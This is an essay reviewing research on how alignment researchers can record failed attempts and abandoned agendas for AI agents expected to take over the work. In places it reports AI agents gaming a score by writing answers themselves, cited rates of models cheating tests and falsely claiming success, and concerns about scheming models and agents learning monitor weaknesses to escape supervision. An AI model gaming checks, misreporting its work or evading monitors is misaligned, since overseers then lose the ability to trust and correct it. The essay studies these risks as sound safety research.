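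Another task was to write a program that gets GPT-3.5, an old and weak model, to solve 165 programming problems. The official solution solved 21. One earlier agent had bypassed GPT-3.5 by writing answers itself for problems it recognised. It scored below the official solution, but the record listed its approach as a promising direction. Within ten minutes, the agent with the record planned to use the same approach, and after four and a half hours its program was solving 78 problems. The agent without the record spent about six hours adjusting its prompts and got stuck at 39 before it discovered the approach, which raised its score to 68.

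Liu and colleagues present this as saving six hours of exploration. But the task was to get answers out of the weaker model, so supplying them by hand arguably defeats its purpose. A record of what scored well can pass on ways to game a score along with good ideas, which is a serious drawback if the readers are agents doing alignment research.

Agents also don't always heed warnings in the record. In a task about training a chatbot, the supplied code sometimes rewarded answers that contained only punctuation, which ruined the model over successive rounds. The record named the problem and gave the fix, but the agent that had the record still ran into the problem almost three hours in.

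### Why the record held the stronger model back

On the two remaining tasks, the agent with the record started well but finished behind. The first task was to write a fast program to add up a hundred million integers on a graphics chip. The agent with the record improved on the starting score within 11 minutes by using a design from the earlier runs, then spent hours debugging that design. The agent without the record had no score for the first 37 minutes, but soon afterwards it noticed that the inputs were small enough to store in eight bits each. Together with another change, this cut the data the program had to move to about a quarter. No run in the record had tried this. The agent with the record considered eight-bit storage once, in passing, but never tested it.

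The second task was to build a model that fills in missing words, without using several of the standard components. The agent without the record chose one architecture, refined it for the full eight hours, and scored 0.69 (lower is better). The agent with the record built and trained one alternative after another from the list of earlier ideas. None beat the simple design, and the agent finished with a score of 1.02.

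The record made the agent's search narrower on one task and less focused on the other. On both, the agent spent its time on options that earlier agents had written down, even though the same model could do better without the record.

The team ran the same two tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the previous version of the model, and got the opposite result. On the adding task, where lower is also better, the older model reached 0.27 with the record and stayed at its starting score of about 0.64 without it. On the missing-words task it scored 0.73 with the record and 1.03 without, so with the record it did almost as well as the newer model working alone. The older model didn't think of the eight-bit trick, and a list of things to try was better than its own first guesses. Liu and colleagues conclude that a record's value seems to depend on how much it contains that the reader couldn't discover alone.

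If that is right, it matters a great deal for anyone writing for future systems. The agents that take over alignment research will probably be more capable than the agents whose failures they read about, and in some respects more capable than the people. An approach may have failed in 2026 only because the model was too weak or the team ran out of time. An entry saying only that it doesn't work could needlessly discourage a better researcher from trying it. Liu and colleagues suggest marking each entry with the kind of model that produced it, and perhaps hiding parts of the record from agents that would do better without them. A human researcher could similarly note how hard she tried and whether she blames the idea or the execution. If agents are cheap to run, a team could also give the record to only some of them.

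The evidence for this reversal is weak. Each condition had only one run, and chance would usually produce a three-to-two split across the tasks if the record made no difference to final scores. The comparison with the older model covers only two tasks. The experiment's software also reminded agents every 15 turns to revisit the record, which may have caused some of their fixation on it.

Removing the successful attempts may have distorted the result too. Agents with the record noted that no earlier run had beaten the official score and took this to show how hard the task was. On the adding task, the team lists the best score in the record among the things that anchored the agent. But every better attempt had been removed, so the record would have made the task look hard even if it wasn't. A researcher who writes up her failures separately from her successes could mislead readers in the same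 way.

The team left out two of RE-Bench's seven tasks because the earlier runs on them offered no usable record of failure. A project log excerpted in the appendix shows that an earlier version of the experiment included one of these tasks. The agent with the record did worse on it, scoring 0.644 against 0.806 for the agent without the record.

### A form for each failure

Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tested a much shorter kind of record. When an attempt fails, a separate agent called the curator reads the code, the output and any notes, then fills in a form saying what the first agent tried, what happened, why the attempt failed and what to try instead. The curator fills in the form so that the record doesn't rely on the first agent's own flattering account of how close it came.

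For some fields the curator has to choose from a fixed list. It classifies the fault as one of implementation, communication or method, with hypothesis and measurement as further options in physics problems. It records whether the failure is local, holds under certain conditions or is general, and how conclusive the evidence is. It also recommends retrying, changing the method, narrowing the claim or abandoning the route. Finally, it rates the risk, up to a high risk of false progress.

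Before its next experiment, the research agent has to mark each record as adopted or rejected and give a reason. This might help agents like those of Kirgis and colleagues, which failed to tell serious objections from minor ones. Being able to reject records might also keep a strong agent from following a weaker one's advice. Wang didn't compare agents under this rule with agents that had the same records without it, so the rule's separate effect is unknown.

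In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 38 tasks under five conditions. The tasks came from ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis problems from published science, and were chosen because a program can check the answers. The task counts below were calculated from the pass rates.

| What the agent had to go on | Tasks passed, out of 38 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, no record | 12 | 31.6% |
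| Fresh attempt, no record | 12 | 31.6% |
| One record of one failed attempt | 14 | 36.8% |
| Raw code and error output, over three rounds | 17 | 44.7% |
| One record summarising three failed rounds | 18 | 47.4% |

A single record therefore helped with two more tasks than a blind retry, and the longer record helped with one more than raw error output. Differences that small could easily be luck. The second comparison is also biased towards the record, because the agent that received it was making a fourth attempt at tasks where the raw-output method had stopped after three.

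Wang emphasises that the records are compact. The longer one is 795 tokens, compared with 1,109 for the raw output. But in total, including the curator's work, the longer record used about 101,000 tokens per task, while the raw-output method used about 56,000. The extra tokens are worth using only if other agents reuse the record.

In one task, an agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It tried three variants of the same neural network, and each ran out of time because the machine had no GPU. The curator identified this shared cause and recommended ordinary linear regression, which passed. The raw output from those attempts contained the same three failures, so the improvement came from the curator's diagnosis and recommendation. If this is typical, the most useful part of an alignment researcher's record is her view of what her failures have in common, and a plain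 list of them would help much less.

### Carrying failures over to new problems

All of those records concerned the task the agent was about to retry. Wang also tested whether failures on some problems help with others, using a recently proposed system of equations in which a current and a wave affect each other. Agents first ran stress tests on this system and on simpler related systems, producing 43 records of failures and 15 of successes. Other agents then used the records on three new problems, with up to three rounds per problem.

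The agents solved none of the three problems without records, one with only the successes, and all three with either the failures alone or both. Wang explains that a numerical method that works on a simplified equation often breaks on the full system, so records of successes can mislead an agent, while records of failures show where the method breaks. On a different pair of coupled equations, agents solved none of four problems without records and two with an earlier version of the same collection, which contained both successes and failures.

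These numbers are very small, and the problems were less new than they sound. In one, an agent noted that the records already contained a setting that worked on exactly the same starting wave. The record counted as a failure because an earlier method had broken down on that wave, but it also included the fix.

A higher pass rate here also doesn't necessarily mean better science. One problem asked whether a certain kind of wave survives a small disturbance, and an answer passed only if a single dominant peak remained at the end. The agent with only the records of successes found that the wave broke up. It attributed this to the physics instead of adjusting the simulation until the wave survived, so it failed the test, a result Wang labels a "physics-honest fail".

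Nearly all the failures in both papers came from AI agents that had worked for hours on a problem with an automatic score. An alignment researcher's failures may come from months of work, and she may still not know whether the idea was wrong. Her records could be more useful than the agents' records because they contain experience that an agent can't reproduce in a few hours. They could also be more misleading, because there may be no score that stops improving when an agent follows a bad entry. No independent team seems to have replicated either experiment.

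### Agents that began with the literature

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested agents on alignment problems. It shows which kinds of human knowledge the agents used and which they could do without, though it wasn't designed to test records of failure. The study covered ten known kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the behaviour out of a small open model.

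Before the research agents started, four other AI agents searched the published literature and wrote a shared survey. Each entry explained a method, when it should work and how to reproduce it. The research agents then proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks for that behaviour. They posted every result to a shared forum, and each kept a file of the methods it had tried and their scores. A run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

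The best method for each behaviour also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a test closer to real practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model had an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The result still suggests that trying many methods can make up for a lack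 of experience when a benchmark can separate good methods from bad ones.

A second comparison is more relevant to writing up past work. The team gave 30 new runs one human idea each and told them to implement it faithfully, then build on it. These runs did about as well as 30 runs that chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, the team also tried giving each of the five agents in a group a different human idea. These groups explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared after about 20 methods, and they did no better than groups without human ideas.

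A researcher could take this as a reason not to write up her ideas, at least for training methods against behaviours that already have good benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about other records, because the human ideas were fresh proposals and contained no history of what the researchers had tried and abandoned. Chen and colleagues also warn that the comparison doesn't test whether human ideas help at all, since both groups had already read the same literature survey, which was full of human ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach that researchers had published in 2023.

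The team also removed parts of the set-up one at a time on the sycophancy problem. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one the agents closed:

- With the full set-up they closed 23.3%, and without the shared forum 17.1%.
- Without internet access they closed 29.4% if they had the survey, and 20.7% if they didn't.

This is the only evidence in the study that a record of earlier attempts helps agents working on alignment, and it is weak. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these gaps. The forum also held successes and working code, so the loss can't be attributed to the missing records of failures alone.

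Reading the literature may narrow the search here too. On most behaviours, the agents settled on a single family of methods partway through the run, usually the one that dominated the literature. In two extra runs, the team let an agent train a method only if an AI judge found it surprising enough. On power seeking, the resulting method matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks and did much better in an open-ended audit, in which another AI invents situations to draw out the bad behaviour. On sycophancy, the resulting method did better on the benchmarks but worse in the audit.

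The agents also relied on human judgement built into the set-up. People had chosen the behaviours, checked the benchmarks by hand and decided to score several at once. That last decision mattered because gains on one benchmark didn't reliably carry over to others. When the team scored a group of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, which tests whether the model ignores instructions hidden in its data, the agents' method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. An agent that saw only its own score would have counted this as a success. Where a behaviour has no benchmark yet, the agents have no score to improve.

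The missing experiment would give agents a human alignment researcher's own failed attempts. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues could be adapted for this with little extra work. One group of agents would get only the research question, and another would also get the original researchers' folder of abandoned approaches. Each group would include several runs and at least two models of different strength. The original researchers would then grade the agents' papers without knowing which agents had seen the folder.

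## What is gained by recording why a research agenda was chosen or dropped?

A research direction, like a single attempt, can end because the idea was wrong or because the people trying it ran out of time. When a team abandons a direction, it stops publishing on it, and everyone else has to guess why.

Suppose the researcher with the folder once tried to build a monitor that reads transcripts of AI agents at work and flags deception. Her paper reports a pilot on 300 transcripts, in which the monitor did slightly better than an existing one, though the difference could have been due to chance. Her agenda reasoning adds that she had assumed deception leaves traces in what an agent writes, and that she had considered examining the model's internal activity instead, but her team had no access to it. She stopped because an expert needed twenty minutes to label each transcript, so labelling the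 10,000 she wanted would have taken three people more than six months. She would have continued if labelling had been faster, and would have decided the idea was wrong if a larger pilot had shown no improvement.

Someone who reads only the paper in 2028 will think the method was weak. If the researcher also recorded that she stopped because labels were too expensive, that reader can check whether AI systems now label transcripts as accurately as her experts did. If they do, a successor can run the study she couldn't afford.

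A successor's next step depends on why the direction was dropped. If an experiment contradicted the central assumption, she should check that experiment before doing any other work on the idea. If the tools didn't exist or the money ran out, she should find out what the work would cost now. If the team lost interest, or its only enthusiast changed jobs, that is hardly evidence against the idea. Often several of these are true at once, and the people involved disagree about which mattered most.

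### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity. It represents that activity as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a long list. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something a person can understand, such as a question mark or a threat of violence.

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science. Eleven months later, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was deprioritizing this research.

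Nobody knows a model's true concepts, so the team could not check the latents against them and looked for a practical test instead. They reasoned that if autoencoders were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already be competitive with simpler methods at something useful. They tested this on the task of spotting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They compared autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples and reads the model's activity directly.

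The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts. The hard part of the test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. Some of these prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction. The team expected a classifier built on a few latents to do well on this part because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

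The opposite happened. On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier using a single latent couldn't fit the training data. One using about twenty latents fit the data and handled new prompts of a familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information. When the team trained linear probes on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, scores fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts, compared with about 0.002 on familiar ones.

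The autoencoders did help the team find one flaw in the training data. A latent that responded to question marks led them to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues also explained their decision, which a results paper could have left out. This experiment alone wouldn't have changed their direction, but other researchers had reported disappointing results on probing, on removing knowledge from models and on steering them, and most successes came from narrow or contrived tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at exposing accidental patterns in data, though it could not rule out other uses. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers added that their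 findings had become substantially more negative since an earlier post. This support is not fully independent, because two members of the DeepMind team also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

Smith and colleagues also said they might return if they found an important and tractable research question or saw real progress on the known faults. They thought the Matryoshka autoencoder, a recent variant, was promising. In the meantime they planned to study models deliberately made deceptive, models that reason at length before answering, and differences between models.

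The team admitted that they understood little about the result. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail this test. The autoencoders might also have learned the right concepts badly, missed some of them, or represented accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones. The first possibility suggests a fundamental problem with using the method for such tasks, while poorly learned concepts might only need better training. The team guessed that several explanations were partly true.

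With these details, a successor can judge when the decision might not apply. The linear probe outperformed autoencoders on a task with thousands of labelled examples. Somebody looking for bad behaviour that nobody has labelled or thought of yet can't train such a probe, so the strongest argument against autoencoders is much weaker in that case. The team still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring mysterious failures.

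Researchers disagreed about what the experiment had tested. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a flawless autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task, so the result was evidence about the usefulness of interpretability in general. He thought the field had chosen its practical tasks poorly. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that a large gap still counted against autoencoders, because it meant they had failed to find a concept people need. Arthur Conmy, another author, said he had become less hopeful about interpretability more broadly and had mostly moved to other work.

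This exchange is useful to a successor because the participants draw different conclusions from the same numbers. Marks thought interpretability was mainly valuable for supervising a model's thinking when no data isolates the part that matters. He had never counted on getting a complete list of the model's concepts, but many others had hoped to check such a list for anything dangerous, so the experiment gave them much more reason to change course.

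The post also took little effort for a piece of research writing. Smith and colleagues described it as snippets that they didn't consider suitable for a paper, and they published it with a couple of "TODO" notes still in the text. A moderator of the forum LessWrong still promoted it, partly because it explained the change of direction as well as the negative result.

### A plan with a new version every year

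Around the end of each year, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, publishes a version of *The Plan*, which describes his agenda. After the original and a 2022 update, Wentworth (2023) went through everything again from the beginning in somewhat more detail.

His plan begins with theoretical work to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, well enough that interpretability works and keeps working in new situations. Researchers would then look through an AI system's internal concepts for a target they would want the system to aim at. Finally, they would "retarget the search" by pointing the system's own problem-solving machinery at that target.

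The outline in Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* is almost word for word the same. He says the plan has changed little over the past few years, and he wrote the 2024 and 2025 posts as updates to the 2023 version, which still has the full argument. So these versions differ mainly in how fully he explains the plan.

A series like this is useful even when the author's views don't change. Someone who found only the 2023 post would have to guess whether its author still believed it after two more years of rapid progress in AI. The later posts make that clear, and they add up to a few pages a year.

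They don't settle whether he was right to keep going. Because his plan puts theory first, disappointing results from an interpretability tool are unsurprising, but it is also hard to say which results would count against the plan. A plan can stay the same because the evidence keeps supporting it, or because no evidence from the past few years could have changed it, and a successor needs to know which. A sentence each year on what would have made him drop a step would help a successor more than restating the steps.

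### Research that stayed private

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit and one of the oldest organisations working on alignment, began a new set of research directions. In *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Axios (2018), in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

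MIRI did publish its broad aims. Developers build today's AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to improve its outputs, and the resulting systems are hard to understand. MIRI wanted a different foundation that would be transparent from the start. Soares said that the team wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, but he kept the technical details private. He also wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

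Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because they thought they were moving too slowly to finish before AI became as capable as people. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the work. Soares still had some hope in the theory, but noted that a rescue would take time away from looking for a better plan.

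Outsiders can therefore learn what MIRI hoped would work, when its leaders lost confidence and roughly why, but not which designs the team tried, where each one got stuck or whether any part worked. Without those details, they can't decide between Soares's three explanations. That matters to anyone with a similar idea, because a flawed theory would be a warning, while bad execution would be a reason to try again.

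The speed problem is the reason most likely to have changed since 2020, because AI agents can now write and test code far faster than MIRI's staff could. A successor might reasonably want to assign some agents to the abandoned project, but what MIRI published would give them little more than a list of themes to start from.

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that in some research areas nobody outside MIRI really knew what MIRI had tried. MIRI's staff had described their strategic mistakes, but the writer knew of no detailed post-mortems of their technical approaches that others could check.

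An outsider commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) made a milder request. They asked MIRI to at least report, for projects too dangerous to describe, the hours spent, the general kind of project and whether it was still active. An employee replied that people overestimate how much MIRI withholds because of danger, and that it doesn't publish complete lists mainly because it wants the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one to donors. The same employee, giving a personal opinion, called a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" even though it had produced essentially nothing. It is unclear from outside MIRI whether this was the project that Soares gave up on in December 2020 or a later one.

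### Reasons for not publishing

Soares's main safety worry was that a better understanding of how to build alignable AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He used two mathematical examples to explain why this is hard to predict. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, which controls rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, it should share them widely. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it helped researchers develop the machine learning that does. Insights of that kind could speed up dangerous work many years later, and their discoverers might not foresee this.

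He also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers reported avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet examined, and said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. These reports come from people who already favoured the policy, but the effect is believable.

Some of Soares's reasons had nothing to do with danger. Explaining half-formed ideas takes a lot of time, and he expected MIRI to make faster progress without doing it. He compared its work to the journals of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed their content in a few equations, and most scientists could sensibly wait for those. But by Soares's own account, Maxwell got there by reading Faraday's work, so Faraday had to write the journals and somebody had to have access to them. AI readers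 strengthen this objection, since they can easily get through hundreds of pages of rambling.

Soares accepted that the policy had substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get outside criticism. It would also do less to speed up other people's work, though this worried him less. Releasing findings later would leave others less time to build on them.

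By his own argument, the risk that sharing an insight will advance capabilities shrinks as powerful AI gets closer, because the insight then has little time to change how people build it. This weakens the case for secrecy for researchers who expect automation within a few years. But AI agents may now turn an insight into a more capable model much faster than people could have in 2018.

The danger also depends on what the record contains. Smith and colleagues explained a major change of direction without giving anyone an obvious way to make models more powerful. Even people who kept their own technical work private have wanted to see other people's plans. Rob Bensinger reports in *A challenge for AGI organizations* that Yudkowsky and Soares strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its approach to alignment, although they disagreed with the approach. They also challenged Anthropic and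 DeepMind to do the same. But a reason can sometimes reveal the method. For example, writing that a project was stopped because it made the model much better at planning could help a competitor build a more capable model.

Published explanations can also end up in the training data of the models they describe. If a team explains that it abandoned a monitor because a model could fool it in a particular way, a later model might learn the trick. Text that repeatedly describes AI systems as deceptive might also make a model more likely to act that way. It is unclear how much a few more pages would add to what is already public. Writers can include a distinctive string of characters that marks a document for exclusion from training, but this only works if developers respect the marker and people who copy the text keep it. Even if filtering works, a model that has never read about alignment failures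 may be worse at alignment research.

A restricted archive avoids some of these problems. Soares listed other closed safety groups and groups with a strong commitment to security as possible readers of findings that MIRI didn't want to make public. The Effective Altruism Forum critic proposed an organisation that shares work internally but not with outsiders, or perhaps a closed annual conference. A laboratory could let its research agents consult an archive without training any model on it.

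This doesn't help much if the agents are the danger. An agent trying to escape supervision could learn a monitor's weaknesses from the archive as easily as from its training data. A team could give agents the general reasons for dropping a direction but withhold the details of any test it still uses on them.

Somebody also has to keep deciding what to release from an archive. MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities in 2023, and some of the people who had worked on the abandoned research had already left. Its staff had long wanted to release one internal document from 2017, but they repeatedly failed to produce a revision they liked and eventually published Yudkowsky's original draft with few changes. A researcher who writes a restricted note could save her successors this trouble by adding a date after which they may publish it unrevised.

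### Reasons that people find afterwards

People who explain a past decision tend to make it look tidier than it was. They forget the doubts they had at the time, and they would rather give a scientific reason than say they were tired of the project. A successor who trusts such an account could remove the stated obstacle and still be held back by the real one.

The autoencoder case shows how this could happen without dishonesty. Nanda said the experiment was just one factor in his change of mind, though a more emotionally salient one. It also fills much of the post, so a reader could easily overestimate its importance. He added that team members disagreed about how much weight it deserved.

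Dated evidence is the best protection against hindsight. When Marks claimed that he had never relied on complete and precise interpretability, he supported this with private messages and a description of his research that he had written in April 2024. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares in predicting how much progress the organisation would make in different areas that year. Such predictions let outsiders compare what researchers expected with what happened. Soares's remark in 2018 that nobody expected the new research to die soon does this on a small scale, and leaving that embarrassing sentence in public view makes his later account more credible. By contrast, outsiders cannot check the MIRI employee's claim that staff are "pretty calibrated" about their chances of success for projects whose forecasts stayed private.

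A reason can also be worth recording even if it wasn't the real motive, because others can still test it. Anyone can check whether linear probes still beat autoencoders, whatever the team's motives were in 2025. Reasons that people leave out, such as a manager's preference or a colleague's departure, are a bigger problem. It would help to write the note in the week of the decision and ask someone who opposed the decision to add a paragraph.

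### Old framings

A record of why an agenda was chosen or dropped can keep successors inside the author's view of the problem. An agenda is more restrictive than the lists of earlier attempts that distracted some AI agents, because it also defines which questions matter. Someone who starts from the DeepMind post may spend a year trying to make autoencoders beat linear probes when neither method suits her question. A prominent team's decision to leave can also put people off a direction that still has promise, as happened with Thurston and foliations. Smith and colleagues tried to prevent this by saying they didn't think autoencoders were useless or that everyone should stop working on them.

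Leaving the reasons unrecorded can also constrain later researchers. Papers written when researchers were enthusiastic about a direction stay in the literature, and readers absorb their assumptions without seeing anyone question them. Anthropic's agents, for instance, mostly kept to one published approach to sycophancy. If researchers leave a direction without saying why, a model that learns the field from its papers may conclude that the most popular approach was also the most successful. The DeepMind post at least records that the team had come to doubt whether a model's "true concepts" exist.

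Leaving failures unpublished can also discourage researchers from proposing ideas of their own. The Effective Altruism Forum critic suspected that some researchers were afraid to suggest unusual ideas because they imagined MIRI had already tried them, failed, and never written it up. This is one person's impression, but the reasoning is sound. People who hear only a rumour that an idea failed may avoid every version of it, even though a published account would rule out only the version that was tested, under the conditions described.

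## What is the case for spending the time on new results?

Nobody has worked out how to check whether an AI system's alignment research is correct, so even a complete record of every abandoned agenda wouldn't contain the answer. People will need at least a partial answer before handover, when they have to decide whether to trust the systems taking over the research.

### Results people need before handover

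Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) sorts research by how people judge it. They judge some work by a number, such as how often a model cheats on coding tests. They judge what Carlsmith calls normal science by whether an experiment was well run, whether the explanation fits the data and what it predicts. Much alignment research is like this, and he is fairly optimistic about automating it because scientists have a good record of judging such work. Conceptual research is harder because no experiment or proof can settle it by the time people have to judge it. They can only think and argue about it, as philosophers do, and philosophers' disagreements tend to last. Definitions of agency, overall safety strategies and arguments that a system is safe to deploy are often conceptual.

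Carlsmith classifies research by which checks are available, however original the idea. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could test it, so he doesn't class it as conceptual research. Work can also move between the groups. Deceptive alignment was once purely theoretical, but researchers can now test parts of it on real models. Finding a way to test an argument that people could previously only debate makes that part of the field easier to hand to agents.

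Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first, then using it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. For example, a developer could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce them with the model's help. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps readers find them. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without first making major conceptual advances that no experiment can check. If he is right, people need to produce fairly few results themselves.

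One commenter thought *Can we safely automate alignment research* underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release and found very different numbers. Somebody has to work out what each figure means before using any of them. Agents that run sound experiments could likewise draw unsound conclusions, as happened in the shadow evaluations.

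Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even without trying to sabotage anything. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. People can't release a possibly dangerous system to see what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to decide how much those substitutes reveal, which people often judge badly.

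Training agents to satisfy human reviewers could make the problem worse by removing the mistakes reviewers notice and leaving the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Some current errors are much cruder. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. They expect errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

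Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each describe a test with a one-in-ten chance of missing a scheming model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But suppose they all depend on the same theory of how models acquire personas, the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and none of the tests works if it is. Then the chance that all ten miss it is at least one in twenty. The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues also use the example of ten papers with a shared assumption. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share weights and training data, so their errors are likely to be more similar.

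This argument is untested, because nobody has measured whether agents' alignment papers contain more hidden errors than people's. It differs from Carlsmith mainly on whether agents' empirical work will be reliable enough to help fix the rest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even an apparently clear-cut task, such as searching a model for bad behaviour, involves judgement about what to look for and how to interpret it. Chen and colleagues' small, single-benchmark experiment showed how this can go wrong.

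Human researchers can work on these problems now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also want tests of whether agents can combine evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason, and ways to condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check.

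They also suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a finished human project, then comparing its next steps with those of the people who completed it. The project would have to be more recent than the agent's training data. The researcher's folder would then be material for a new result, provided she kept the dated drafts as well as the final paper.

People may not have to solve alignment before handover. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a hope that the first trusted systems will be good enough to improve the alignment and judgement of their successors. It guesses that, with a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers, such systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, but it adds that a good start may be very hard to achieve and difficult to recognise. On this view, people have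 less research to finish themselves, but it is very important that they assess the first systems correctly.

### Unfinished agendas as directions for AI

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that researchers who expect automation soon shouldn't drop work that would take people decades to finish. One example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Once AI systems can do research, people can direct them to any line of work that someone has developed far enough to describe. If nobody has done this for agent foundations, people will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. Even a very incomplete agenda can therefore be useful as a prompt. The argument holds even if automation is almost certain to come soon.

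In the highest-rated reply to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to decide to spend the agents' time on the agenda. If an AI lab's leaders don't respect a research direction, their agents probably won't pursue it, and the earlier work will have been largely wasted. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should focus on making their direction credible and getting wide agreement on how it would help. He acknowledged that agents might recognise a neglected idea's value themselves, or have enough freedom to pursue it without permission.

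John Wentworth, who wrote *The Plan*, thought laboratory leaders would matter little, because no laboratory stays far ahead for long and outsiders can direct a nearly leading model themselves if even one laboratory sells access to it. He thought researchers should instead build the skills they would need to use AIs well for research.

Lucas Teixeira objected that outsiders would have the models but not the computing power, because laboratories that can automate research may keep most of it for their own projects. Outside alignment work could then speed up but still fall behind capabilities. Wentworth replied that selling access would still make commercial sense, and he doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research.

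The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle this. Few outsiders could afford nearly as many agents as Anthropic runs, but the Claude agents in the shadow evaluations lacked judgement rather than money. Wentworth's reply is probably more convincing for agent foundations, which needs few large experiments, than for research that involves training big models.

Thane Ruthenis described how outsiders could lose access to the best models. Laboratories might stop selling them once they become too useful for cyberattacks, or sell them only to large, verified customers. If progress accelerates, a model released 90 days behind the leader might also be far weaker than it. Ruthenis suggested that an organisation on good terms with a laboratory could arrange early access for trusted alignment researchers.

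A researcher can act on this exchange without predicting who will control the agents. Either way, she needs an account of her agenda that someone who hasn't worked on it can understand. If laboratory leaders decide, the account has to persuade them that the agenda matters, and if she can direct the agents herself, it has to be precise enough for them to follow.

Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. Deep theory also takes time away from monitoring today's models or working on policy. He suspected motivated reasoning too, because theorists would welcome an argument for continuing their work. His factor of ten has no calculation behind it. Even if it is right, long-term theory that started out valuable enough could still be worth doing,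 but it would have to compete with more immediate work.

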